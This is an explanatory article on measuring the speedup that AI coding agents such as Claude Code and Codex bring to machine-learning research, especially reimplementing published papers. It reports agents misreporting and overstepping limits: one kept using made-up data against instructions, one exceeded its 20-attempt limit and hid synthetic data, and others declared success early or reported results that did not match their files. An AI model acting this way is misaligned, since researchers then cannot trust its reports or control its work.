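# How much AI coding agents speed up machine-learning research: reimplementing papers and running parallel experiments

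## What a speedup figure compares

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI model that reads files, writes code, runs commands and acts on the results with little human input. Machine-learning researchers use these agents to run many experiments at the same time and to reimplement published methods, which means writing new code from a paper's description without the authors' code. Researchers who work this way often report finishing several times faster than before.

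Published figures for AI-assisted work in general run from a net loss of time to a hundredfold gain. Better agents and easier tasks explain part of that range. The rest comes from differences in what people timed, when they stopped timing and what they compared the result with.

### What an agent does, and where the time goes in a project

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, checks the result and repeats until the task is finished. An agent told to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant source files, edit the code and run the tests again. A person can interrupt at any point, or leave the agent working and start a second session on another copy of the project.

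Reimplementing a paper takes many more rounds of the same loop. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) gave Codex the source text of four papers but not the original code. The agent had to work out each method, program it, run the experiments, compare its outputs with the published claims and write a report.

Coding is one part of an empirical machine-learning project. Researchers start with an idea, then write code to test it, which often includes reimplementing older methods for comparison. They then run training, in which a computer adjusts a model's parameters on data for anything from minutes to weeks. Finally, they analyze the results and write them up. The order is less tidy in practice, because an odd result in the analysis sends them back to the code. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) lists reimplementing older methods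 among the phases that take the most calendar time, along with literature surveys and data processing.

Agents shorten some of this more than the rest. A training run that takes six hours on the available hardware still takes six hours when an agent starts it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents carry out whole projects, from idea to finished paper, and all three spent most of their time on experiments.

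### Ratios and percentages

Speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A speedup of 2x means half the time, 1x means no change, and anything below 1x means the work took longer with AI.

Many studies give percentage changes in time instead, and the conversion is easy to get wrong. If the time changes by a fraction *p*, which is negative when the task takes less time, the speedup is 1 / (1 + *p*). A task that takes 19% longer with AI has a speedup of 1 / 1.19, or 0.84x, not 0.81x. A task that takes 18% less time has a speedup of 1 / 0.82, or 1.22x. When the time savings are large, a small change in the percentage changes the ratio a lot. An 80% reduction in time is a 5x speedup, and a 90% reduction is 10x.

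Both worked percentages come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has run two trials with open-source software developers. METR (2026) reports the results as changes in time, with a 95% confidence interval for each group. These changes convert to speedups as follows.

| Group of developers | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
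| Late 2025, returning from the first trial | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

METR words the second row as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time, but this could be misread as a slowdown. The word "faster" is also ambiguous. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* says that developers in an experiment with GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant, finished a programming task "55.8% faster". The speedup is 2.26x if that means 55.8% less time, but 1.56x if it means 55.8% more work per hour. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the same result as 56% less time, so 2.26x is correct.

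To summarise a speedup across many tasks, one can average the ratios of the separate tasks or compare the total hours with and without AI. Lijo reanalysed the 246 tasks of METR's first trial and got a slowdown of 19% or 24% (0.84x or 0.81x), depending on the choice of summary. The two methods can also disagree about whether AI saves time. In an example Lijo constructed, AI slows down the typical task but speeds up the long ones, so the geometric mean of the task ratios shows a 10.5% increase in time while the total hours fall by 10.4%. Lijo recommends the total, which seems right for anyone who wants to know how many hours a group of researchers saved.

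Machine-learning researchers also use "speedup" to mean that a program runs faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible, contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. METR calls this a 31x speedup, but the figure measures how much faster the training code runs, not how quickly anyone did research.

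### One project, four ratios

Before anyone can divide one time by another, they have to choose a clock, a finishing line and a baseline.

A speedup figure can be based on elapsed time, which runs from start to finish and includes waiting for agents and training runs, or on attention time, the hours a person spends prompting, reading and checking. For a reimplementation, the time can be measured until the code first runs end to end, whether or not its results are right (time to runnable), or, more strictly, until the code reproduces the paper's stated result within a tolerance fixed in advance (time to match). The baseline is the time the same work would have taken without AI, which people measure, remember or guess.

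In a hypothetical example, a researcher reimplements a paper by hand. The code first runs after 12 hours of work and matches the paper's result after 40. With an agent, the code first runs after 1 hour, including 15 minutes the researcher spends on prompts and checks. It matches the paper's result after 10 hours, including 5 hours of the researcher's time.

| Finishing line | Clock | By hand | With an agent | Speedup |
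|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code first runs | Elapsed | 12 h | 1 h | 12x |
| Code first runs | Attention | 12 h | 0.25 h | 48x |
| Results match | Elapsed | 40 h | 10 h | 4x |
| Results match | Attention | 40 h | 5 h | 8x |

All four figures are correct, so a researcher who reports "48x" and a sceptic who answers "more like 4x" could be describing the same project. Most of the difference comes from what happens after the first run, which takes 28 of the 40 hours by hand and 9 of the 10 elapsed hours with the agent. The agent therefore made the work up to the first run 12 times faster, but the rest only about 3 times faster.

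In the example, the researcher works through all 40 hours by hand, so the baseline is 40 hours for both elapsed time and attention time. If 10 of those hours had been spent waiting for training runs, the attention baseline would be 30 hours and the speedup in attention time would drop from 8x to 6x. Comparing the old method's elapsed time with the new method's attention time would still give 8x, which overstates the speedup.

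### Elapsed time and attention time

Hans and Bilionis measured elapsed time, including all waiting, from when they gave the agent its first prompt until it first reported completion after passing a set of automatic checks. Their twelve runs took between 1.2 and 13.0 hours. They did not time a person on the same papers, so calculating a speedup would require a baseline from another source.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses attention time. The method divides the day into 10-minute windows and counts each window in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. A window counts only once, even if the person was working with three agents. This is a sensible approximation, but it counts a full ten minutes for one short message and leaves out half an hour of silent reading.

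On long projects, calendar time can far exceed the time a person spends. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project that lasted about ten weeks. Roughly 90% of that was training or waiting in a queue for computers, and the agent was active for the remaining 10%, so an agent that wrote code instantly would have shortened the project by a tenth at best. A human researcher monitored the agent for one to two hours a day during active phases. Even if every day had been active, that would total at most about 140 hours of oversight, plus a limited number of recorded interventions, compared with 1,680 hours on the calendar.

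*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for research agents trying to improve AI systems on five benchmarks. Waiting, submission and grading together took 35% to 95% of each run's elapsed time.

Elapsed time is the better measure when a team cannot choose its next experiment until the current one is done. If the researcher has plenty of other work to do in the meantime, attention time is more useful, though it is harder to record. Some developers in METR's second trial said they had trouble reporting their hours on a task because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent was busy.

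### When to stop the clock

Time to runnable is a popular measure because anyone can tell when the code first runs. It is a weak standard for research code, which can run without crashing and still compute the wrong thing.

Measuring time to match requires deciding beforehand what counts as a match. Hans and Bilionis had the agent break each paper into separate claims and write an acceptance rule for each one before judging its own output. The rule for a number sets how far off the result may be, and the rule for a figure or distribution lists the features that have to reappear. The agent could not declare the job finished until every claim on its list had accepted evidence. Because the agent wrote the rules and a looser rule takes less time to meet, even "time to match" can mean different things in two runs on the same paper.

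Some tests don't define a single point at which the task is finished. *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025), a benchmark of paper replication, splits its papers into 8,316 small items and gives partial credit. It produces a score rather than a time, and an agent that gets half the credit has not necessarily saved half the hours.

Checking can cancel out most of a speedup. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of professional work tasks, it wrote that frontier models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster" than industry experts. As Lijo points out, the GDPval paper gives a speedup of only 1.12x to 1.39x for GPT-5 once an expert reviews each output and redoes the ones that fail. Even if every output were perfect, the time spent on review would keep the speedup below 3.6x. Lijo calls the first way of counting the stopwatch view and the second the ledger view, and argues for the ledger view because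 errors that slip through cause problems for someone later.

The whole projects that Zhang and colleagues ran illustrate why. Kimi Code, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the fastest of the three agents at 4.1 hours, against 6.8 for Codex and 13.0 for Claude Code, so it would rank first if only the time to a finished manuscript counted. But it also had by far the highest share of papers whose reported results did not match the files its experiments had produced, at 77%, compared with 5% for Codex.

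### What the work would have taken without AI

The time a task takes with an agent is usually recorded somewhere, but the time without one has to be estimated because the same person didn't also do the same task without an agent. Any error in that estimate changes the speedup by the same proportion. If the researcher in the invented example misremembers 40 hours as 60, a 4x speedup becomes 6x and an 8x speedup becomes 12x.

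The best baseline is a measured one. In METR's trials, developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The average time on the tasks without AI is a fair baseline for the rest as long as developers follow the assignments, but they are less and less willing to. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also says that few people now want to work without AI, which makes new baseline data hard to collect.

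Surveys rely on respondents' memory. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work, and the median answer for speed was 3x. METR's first trial had already shown that such answers can be badly wrong.

Some speedup figures rely on a guess at how long the work would have taken without agents. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compares about ten eight-hour days of work with agents to the six months that a full-time doctoral student would typically need for the same project. If the student works 40 hours a week, that is 80 hours against roughly 1,040, a 13x speedup. But no student did the project. The six months are a retrospective estimate, as the paper states, and if the true figure were three months, the speedup would be half as large. Some estimates come from language models instead. METR's transcript analysis uses one to estimate how long an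 experienced engineer would have needed, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does the same for engineers who work on Codex. Epoch AI treats its result as only an upper bound on the time saved.

Even with a perfectly accurate baseline, a speedup figure depends on which tasks are compared. In a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The old list of tasks now takes six hours, a speedup of 8 / 6, or 1.33x. If the engineer still spends four hours on code, they make eight changes a day. This new list would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speedup of 12 / 8, or 1.5x. If AI makes code changes five times faster instead, METR gets 1.67x for the old list and 3x for the new one. Researchers might run forty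 experiments because an agent makes them easy to run, when they might have run only six without it. If they then work out how long forty would have taken by hand, they are using the new list.

### Why forecasters want the figure

METR calls the effect of AI tools on developers "an important input to AI R&D acceleration", meaning how much AI could speed up its own development. Faster coding is only one part of that acceleration, and METR researcher Kwa (2026) distinguishes it from a researcher's total output and from the overall pace of AI progress.

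The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the coding speedup directly to forecast when AI will be so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. In its simplest model, the coding speedup minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put the speedup at 2x in mid-2026, the doubling time at five months, and the speedup needed to reach the milestone at 20x. The speedup minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

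The wait depends heavily on the starting value. The evidence the group weighed included METR's trial, with 1.2x at the upper end, and a survey of Anthropic's staff, with an average of 4x. The same calculation gives a wait of about 13 months starting from 4x and 33 months starting from 1.2x.

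## How long it takes to reimplement a published paper

Reimplementing a paper is easier to time than most research because the paper already describes the method and the results it should produce. Agents can be very quick at it, and some researchers report finishing in hours work they would have expected to take days. However, the time savings are clearest before the code first runs, and most problems appear later.

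### From the paper to a first run

A researcher working by hand reads the paper, prepares the data and programs the model. They then write the training loop, the code that feeds data to the model and adjusts its parameters. After a first complete run, they debug until the results come close to the published ones.

An agent reads a paper in minutes. In the runs that Hans and Bilionis timed, it also listed the appendices, figures and data references, and converted the pages to images to catch results that appear only in a plot. But careful reading can't recover what a paper leaves out. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) calls replication "underspecified by definition", because a paper compresses the research behind it. Papers often omit random seeds, data-cleaning steps or training settings. The person or agent reimplementing the paper has to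 guess them, and may not discover a wrong guess until the results fail to match.

Preparing the data can take an agent longer than implementing the method. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 implemented 26 published methods for turning a CT scanner's X-ray measurements into images, and it wrote all of the code. Its hardest job was converting data from a spiral scan into the simpler geometry that the methods needed, with the right calibration. That took many supervised rounds and more human effort than anything else in the study. By contrast, the agent added 13 of the 26 methods in two days.

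The agent saved the most time on writing the model and the training loop. Maier and colleagues call the step from paper to code the main speedup, at a fraction of a day per method. They estimate that a person spent only hours on the 26 methods and their benchmarks, while the agent ran about 1,100 experiments over three weeks. Their estimate of human time is rough because it assumes 7.5 minutes of work for each code change.

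None of these studies separately reports how long it took to get the code running. The closest figure is the fraction of a day, which also includes benchmarking. Hans and Bilionis have the data to calculate it, since their software logged the start and finish of every recorded run and they released the logs, but they published only the times to completion.

Falck and colleagues gave agents 60 minutes and one-seventh of a data-centre GPU to reproduce a single figure from a well-known paper, without seeing the original figure. An hour is often too short to run the published experiment at full size, so the agents were told to run a faithful smaller version. The study scored the quality of the reproductions within that fixed time, so it doesn't show how many hours an agent saves.

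### After the code runs

Charles Low's *On ML Experiments* describes a reimplementation that ran but never matched the original paper's results. Low gave Claude Code a paper on film search and let it work on a rented machine with almost no supervision. The paper's method trains a search model on queries that a language model writes from the text about each film. The agent instead wrote each query as "What movie is" followed by the film's title. Every query then contained its own answer, and accuracy rose above 99%, but the agent carried on without investigating.

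The agent also kept using made-up data in the full run, despite explicit instructions not to. When Low asked why, it replied that the real data had failed to download, then downloaded it on the next instruction. Low gave it the paper's accuracy figures as a target, but its results were far off and it couldn't work out why.

Ordinary software tests do little to catch this kind of error, because the code runs. Low says that even a small choice, such as whether to pad short texts on the left or the right, can change the results significantly. Low hadn't written the code, so it was hard even to guess where the error might be. The attempt would have counted as a success if measured by the time it took to get runnable code.

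Low also tried writing the code piece by piece with the model's help. This gave the cleanest code and the best understanding of it, but it was the slowest approach. At the time of writing, Low was testing a compromise in which the agent works from a detailed specification and a human reviews the work after each phase. This takes more attention time, but it is meant to catch errors before the agent builds on them.

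Even a correct reimplementation may not reproduce the published digits, so an exact match is a poor test of when the work is finished. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had two agents try to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper in social science, where there is usually less randomness than in training a neural network. With the original code, both agents matched every number exactly. Without it, they almost never did, although they reliably reached the paper's main conclusions. A likely cause of the mismatches is that some runs used Python routines whose results differ from the original software's in the third decimal place.

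### Twelve timed runs on four papers

Hans and Bilionis provide the most detailed timings. They chose four papers from scientific machine learning, which applies learning methods to physical systems:

- SINDy (2016) finds short equations that describe how a system changes over time.
- PINN-I (2017) trains neural networks to solve known physical equations. PINN stands for physics-informed neural network.
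- PINN-II (2017) uses the same kind of network to estimate unknown coefficients in an equation.
- PIFT (2023), short for physics-informed information field theory, estimates physical quantities across space or time, along with the uncertainty about them.

Codex, running GPT-5.4, worked on each paper three times from scratch. It had a laptop and access to a university computing cluster, but it wasn't allowed to use the authors' code. Each run began with a standard prompt, followed by ten queued messages telling the agent to continue if it had stopped early. People therefore spent very little time supervising during each run, although Hans and Bilionis didn't measure how much.

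The agent listed a paper's claims and set acceptance rules, then worked on one claim at a time. For each result, it had to record the command, settings, random seed and the passages in the paper that justified its code. Automatic checks rejected direct copies of the paper's figures. According to Hans and Bilionis, an agent given only a prompt often stops after part of the paper or treats its own description of progress as proof. They didn't time any runs without the workflow, so its effect on speed is unknown.

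All twelve runs finished, and 158 claims were marked as matched. The times in the table are estimates from a statistical model of the runs, with 95% intervals.

| Paper | Claims listed in each run | Typical elapsed time | Code runs later replaced, all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINDy | 20, 20, 20 | 1.9 h (1.0 to 4.3) | 1 |
| PIFT | 8, 8, 25 | 2.2 h (1.1 to 4.4) | 3 |
| PINN-I | 8, 8, 8 | 5.0 h (2.5 to 9.9) | 11 |
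| PINN-II | 9, 9, 15 | 6.9 h (3.0 to 13.4) | 10 |

Part of the difference in time between papers comes from training, and the rest comes from correcting details the agent missed or choices that turned out badly. In one attempt at PINN-I, the agent recorded 71 code runs and replaced 11 of them. In each of the other two attempts, it needed only 12 code runs and replaced none.

Repeated runs with the same agent, instructions and paper differed by about a factor of two in elapsed time, so this much variation should be expected from chance alone. A researcher who tries an agent once and reports an 8x speedup could easily have got 4x or 16x on another run.

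The agent also decided how many claims it had to match. In one PIFT run it listed 25, compared with 8 in the others, mainly because it counted the panels of a composite figure separately. The type of acceptance rule varied too. In some runs the agent required a number to fall within a tolerance, while in others it required only that the overall pattern be right. All three runs used the same type of rule for 19 of 20 SINDy claims, but for only 5 of 11 PINN-II claims.

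Hans and Bilionis checked 39 of the numerical results against their own thresholds, taken mostly from the accuracy reported in the papers, and 37 passed. The two failures had errors of 4.8% against a threshold of 1% and 16.4% against a threshold of 10%. The agent had accepted both results. They came from different runs, so by the stricter standard two of the twelve runs weren't finished when timing stopped.

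### Accounts that give both times

Hans and Bilionis have no human baseline for these papers. Some researchers give times for their own projects both with and without an AI agent, but clean examples are scarce, and several of the best-known figures come from work that only resembles reimplementing a machine-learning paper.

In *What My Thirty-Year-Old Algorithm Taught an AI*, the astrophysicist Andrew Jaffe describes a reanalysis of data from the Planck satellite. The job was mostly to make other people's software work together, and Jaffe expected it to take a few days. Claude produced the tables, figures and tests in a few hours, working from the draft paper and public code.

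In a harder project that followed, a newer program of Jaffe's gave wrong answers for small patches of sky. As a check, Claude reimplemented an algorithm that Jaffe and two colleagues had published about 30 years earlier. The two programs agreed on large areas of sky, which ruled out a simple bug. Jaffe doesn't say how long the reimplementation took. Solving the wider problem took many rounds, and Claude sometimes claimed success too early. One of the ideas behind the fix came from Jaffe's experience with the old algorithm.

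Nicholas Runcie's *Scientific Acceleration with Agentic Coding in 2026* (2026) gives a larger gain. Runcie, a doctoral student who applies language models to chemistry, asked Codex for a feature that meant redesigning a core part of the program. Codex took about 30 minutes, and the feature worked the first time. Runcie estimates that this saved three to five days of work, but he later found a simpler way and discarded the feature.

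The next table lists these alongside the accounts from Maier and colleagues and from Low. None of them includes a ratio, so the last column gives one calculated from the times, counting a day as eight working hours. The CT methods needed no conversion because both times are in days.

| Account | What the agent built | Agent | Finishing line | Time with agent | Time without | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
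| Maier and colleagues | 13 published CT methods | Claude Opus 4.8 | Running and benchmarked | 2 days for all 13 | Days to months each | 13x at two days each, 390x at two months |
| Jaffe | Reanalysis from a draft paper | Claude | Tables, figures and tests done | A few hours | A few days, guessed | 8x if both mean three |
| Runcie | A feature in Runcie's own program | Codex | Worked first time, then discarded | 30 minutes | 3 to 5 days, guessed | 48x to 80x |
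| Low | A paper on film search | Claude Code | Paper's accuracy, not reached | Never finished | Days to weeks, typical | None |

No one did the work by hand in any of these cases, so the speedups depend on guesses about how long it would have taken. In the CT row, the time with the agent is well documented, but the speedup still varies thirtyfold depending on that guess. That row also measures how many methods the agent finished per day, which overstates its speed on a single method if it worked on several at once.

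A CT method counted as finished when the agent had a working program with a score on a common benchmark, even if it didn't reproduce the original paper's results. Maier and colleagues note that the agent's versions follow each method's design but may differ in detail from the official code. On one of the two datasets, 11 of the 26 methods did no better than the standard reconstruction they were meant to improve on. Some of these methods may suit that dataset badly, but an error in the new code could produce the same score.

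Accounts of everyday use are more modest. *My week using Claude Code* describes an agent that mostly does what the researcher could have done alone in a few hours, and that never came up with a good research idea. Anthropic's *Long-running Claude*, by contrast, describes projects that take hours instead of days, weeks or even months. Anthropic sells the agent, but it limits the claim to well-defined tasks with clear criteria for success, such as reimplementing a numerical solver. Low's film-search model also had a clear criterion, a target number, but when the agent missed it, the number didn't show which step was wrong.

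Failures from 2025 may also be out of date. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that an attempt to move MHCflurry, a biology program, to the machine-learning library PyTorch failed early that year. The developer Sergey Feldman now blames the models of the time and thinks newer ones can do much of this work alone. But one error found in such projects was a wrongly scaled correction factor, which would have been missed by only checking that test results looked plausible.

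### Eleven papers and a 30-second limit

Suwannik (2026), in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, gave Claude Code eleven papers, one at a time, from fields such as image segmentation, bioinformatics and network security. For each paper, it had to reproduce a published result and then beat it, in up to 20 attempts. According to the agent's own reports, it succeeded with every paper within a single working day.

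The choice of papers made this much easier. Suwannik asked ChatGPT's research tool for papers with public data and code in Python or C++, published after 2021 in a well-ranked journal. The code had to run on at least two datasets within 30 seconds. At that speed, 20 attempts take ten minutes of computing, compared with five days if each attempt required six hours of training.

Suwannik relaxed the 30-second limit for the machine-learning paper because training took much longer, and didn't use the search for the first of the eleven papers. For the rest, the limit excluded the long training runs that an agent can't shorten. "Within a working day" is therefore a poor guide to how long a typical deep-learning paper would take to reimplement.

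The agent could also use the original code where it was available, so most of the eleven were not reimplementations in the strict sense. Its instructions were to choose one measure and one dataset and to stop at the first improvement, however small. Suwannik didn't check the code line by line or run it outside Claude Code, and calls the results preliminary. In the network security case, the original simulator was proprietary, so the agent built a simplified substitute and compared its results with the paper's. In the graph machine learning case, the agent had not beaten the paper's result after 20 attempts. It ignored the limit and continued to 38, when it succeeded with a completely different method.

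Some of the errors resemble Low's. The agent misidentified dataset files in one case and used synthetic data in another, and it presented the results without any warning. Suwannik had to catch these mistakes but gives no figure for the time spent checking.

### How long people take by hand

*ReproducedPapers.org* (Yildiz, Hung and colleagues, 2020) describes a deep-learning course at Delft University of Technology in which groups of two to four students reproduced a paper over eight weeks. Each student spent about 13 hours a week on it, which totals about 104 hours per student, or 208 to 416 hours per group.

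The course staff looked for papers with available data, a clear table or figure to reproduce and modest computing needs. Even so, the success and failure rates on the project's website were both around 40%. The hours also cover learning the subject and writing a blog post, and many groups tested existing code instead of writing their own.

Dividing those hours by the 1.2 to 13.0 hours of Hans and Bilionis's runs gives a speedup of 16x to about 350x. Neither number is reliable enough to quote, because the papers differ, the students were beginners, and the calculation compares hours of human work with elapsed time with an agent.

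Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher, kept a much longer record: over eight years, he tried to implement 255 papers without looking at their original code and succeeded with 162. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), Raff worked out start and finish dates for 90 of the successes. The median implementation time was 53.5 days, and the mean was 218.8 days because some papers took months or years.

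These are calendar days between the first and last recorded dates, and Raff didn't work on any paper continuously. The median paper would have taken about 54 hours of work if Raff averaged an hour a day, or about 13 hours at a quarter of an hour a day. A five-hour agent run would look 11 times faster under the first assumption and less than 3 times faster under the second, and we can't tell from the recorded dates which is closer.

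The 2019 study behind these data, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reports that most of the attempts were for Raff's own software library. It also raises the question of how much the available tools, such as PyTorch, affect reproduction times. Raff's attempts date from 2017 or earlier. Researchers today have better libraries even without an agent, so those libraries account for some of the gap between Raff's times and an agent's.

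The paper's readability also makes a large difference. In Raff's statistical model, excellent readability was associated with a 4.46 times higher rate of completion at any given moment, while low readability cut the rate to about a quarter. Help from the authors may matter even more. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, Raff describes emailing questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the other 24. Authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, so the replies may not explain the whole difference. Still, an agent that works from the paper alone has to find the missing details by trial and error.

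### A copy takes less time than an original

The largest speedup ratios compare the time an agent takes to rebuild something with the time the original took. *Claude Codes*, a collection of users' reports, includes the claim that Claude Code "built in an hour what took a Google team a year". If a working year is 2,000 hours, that would be a 2,000x speedup in total working hours over one person, and more over a team.

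When a team spends a year building a system, that time normally includes deciding what to build, arguing over designs and abandoning versions that fail. Someone who can describe the finished system to an agent has already done most of this. Research involves even more trial and error, because nobody knows at the start whether the idea will work.

Suppose a researcher spent 500 hours on a paper: 420 on ideas that failed and 80 on the code behind the published results. If an agent rebuilds that code in 10 hours, the speedup is 50x relative to the whole project but 8x relative to the work the agent repeated. Even 8x overstates the speedup, because the researcher would also be faster the second time. The 50x figure is almost useless for forecasting how soon the next paper will come, because that paper will also require many hours on ideas that fail.

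The same collection quotes the machine-learning researcher Rohan Anil, who thinks agents would have cut the first six years of Anil's work to a few months. Unlike a reimplementation time, this estimate includes the work of invention. But it compares Anil's memory of those years with a guess about how long the same work would have taken with agents, which nobody has tested.

The agent also knows from the paper that the method works and roughly what the results should be, so when its own results are worse, it can tell that it should keep looking for a bug. The original researchers couldn't know whether a bad result came from a bug or a bad idea.

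Public code for famous papers such as SINDy and physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) has been available for years, and the model may well have seen it in training. Hans and Bilionis could forbid the agent to use that code, but they couldn't remove anything the model had memorized. Their times show no obvious advantage for famous papers. The two PINN papers took longest, and PIFT, which is newer and less well known, took about as long as SINDy. But with only four papers, which need very different amounts of training, a real advantage could easily go unnoticed.

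*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested for recall directly by giving agents anonymised code and data from published studies and asking for the title, authors, journal and year. The agents rarely identified the paper. This is mildly reassuring, but the models may still have seen parts of some studies. Reimplementation also differs because the agent has the paper, including the name of the method, which is a much better cue for remembering code. A fairer test would time agents on papers that came out after the model's training ended.

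Finally, researchers who blog about agents don't have to report failures, so they are more likely to write about an agent that rebuilt a paper overnight than about one that wasted a week. The Delft students had to hand in a report whether or not their reproduction worked, which helps explain why their website has about as many failures as successes.

Leaving out failures can greatly inflate the speedup. Suppose a paper takes 40 hours to reimplement by hand and 5 hours with an agent, but the agent succeeds only half the time and the researcher has to redo the failures by hand. The speedup is 8x if only the successes are counted. Across all papers, the average time is 25 hours (5 hours for the agent's attempt plus half of 40 hours), so the speedup is 1.6x. This assumes that the researcher notices every failure immediately and without any effort.

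## Whether the reproduced results are right

How much time an agent saves on a reimplementation depends on how often its results are right and how long a person takes to check them. In 2026, researchers measured success rates from 15% to over 85% for the best agents they tried. The low figure is for writing a machine-learning method from the paper alone and matching one of its published numbers. The high figure is for social science papers, where success only required a coefficient to have the right sign.

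### How working code misses the published result

Besides leaving out details, papers sometimes describe something different from what their authors ran. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had a language-model agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with the authors' code. The agent retrieved code for 87 of the papers, but there were only 8 for which it found the code behind every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. Most were missing code or differences between the method described in the paper and the one in the code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these reports and judged 1.7% wrong and another 8.3% trivial. An agent that follows such a paper exactly may build something the authors never ran, so its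 results can differ from the published ones even if it makes no mistakes.

Scale is another cause. People often reimplement a paper with less data, a smaller model or fewer training steps because the original experiment would cost too much, but some effects only appear at full size or after a long run. Published papers can have the same problem. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, invited the public to use coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* lists several errors that participants confirmed in the papers, including experiments that stopped too early to reveal counterexamples. Agents may stop experiments much earlier. When OpenAI tested agents on *PaperBench*, the scripts that the agents wrote to reproduce a whole paper ran for an average of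 5.5 minutes out of the 12 hours allowed.

Some attempts replace the paper's test with an easier one. In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant called JIghomena took on a paper about running language models on very long texts, but gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions. The model solved 30% of them. JIghomena also used ten MATH-500 problems for an unrelated paper about splitting a model's work between the cloud and nearby devices, and the same model solved 70%. Neither score is evidence about the method in either paper, and the gap between them shows how noisy a ten-problem sample is. JIghomena did label both attempts "toy-scale", the challenge's term for a test of reduced scale or scope.

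The success rate depends on how closely a reproduced result has to match the original. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers that people had already verified as reproducible. For the three best agents, the reproduced coefficient had the same sign as the original more than 85% of the time, but it fell within the original's 95% confidence interval only a little over 70% of the time. Matching the sign may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether an effect is positive, but a researcher who plans to compare a new method with an old one needs the old one's score to be about right.

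### What agents and people scored on PaperBench

OpenAI released PaperBench in 2025 to test whether agents could replicate recent machine-learning research from scratch. It covers 20 papers that ICML selected for special presentation in 2024. Agents received each paper with a list of clarifications from its authors, which filled in some of the details that papers usually leave out, but they weren't allowed to use the authors' code. OpenAI then reran each agent's code on a clean machine to separate real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

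An original author of each paper helped write its grading scheme. Each of the 8,316 items in the 20 schemes checks whether the agent wrote the right code, whether that code ran as required, or whether the results agreed with the paper. An agent's score is the weighted share of items it passes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the six models, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four scored under 10%.

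OpenAI also recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning. Three of them attempted each paper, and after a week only the one with the best attempt continued. On three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours.

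The speedup therefore depends on the score used for the comparison. At a low score, o1 was many times faster than an expert, but it never reached 41.4%, so it offered no speedup at that level. The experts' hours are also an imperfect baseline for work without AI, because participants could use assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and their recorded hours include time when experiments ran unattended.

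The scores for each kind of item show where the agents fell behind. Claude's scores are averages over all 20 papers, while the human scores cover only three.

| What the item tests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best human attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The right code is there | 35.4% | 72.4% |
| The code ran as required | 1.8% | 20.4% |
| The results agree with the paper | 0.7% | 8.9% |

Claude wrote about half as much of the required code as the experts did but matched less than a tenth as many results. Even the experts matched few results in 48 hours, so a low score partly reflects how much a full replication involves and doesn't necessarily mean the work was poor.

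Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from 2024 and are now several generations old, so their scores are useful mainly as a baseline. Other replication tests have since covered stronger models. These tests differ in how much of the original work the agent receives.

### Matching one number per paper

Reproducing a paper's results gets harder as agents receive less of the original code. Recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, the standard test of reproduction when agents have all the code and only need to rerun it. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to work. AutoExperiment, a benchmark built from four papers, raises the difficulty in steps by removing up to five functions from working code for the agent to rewrite.

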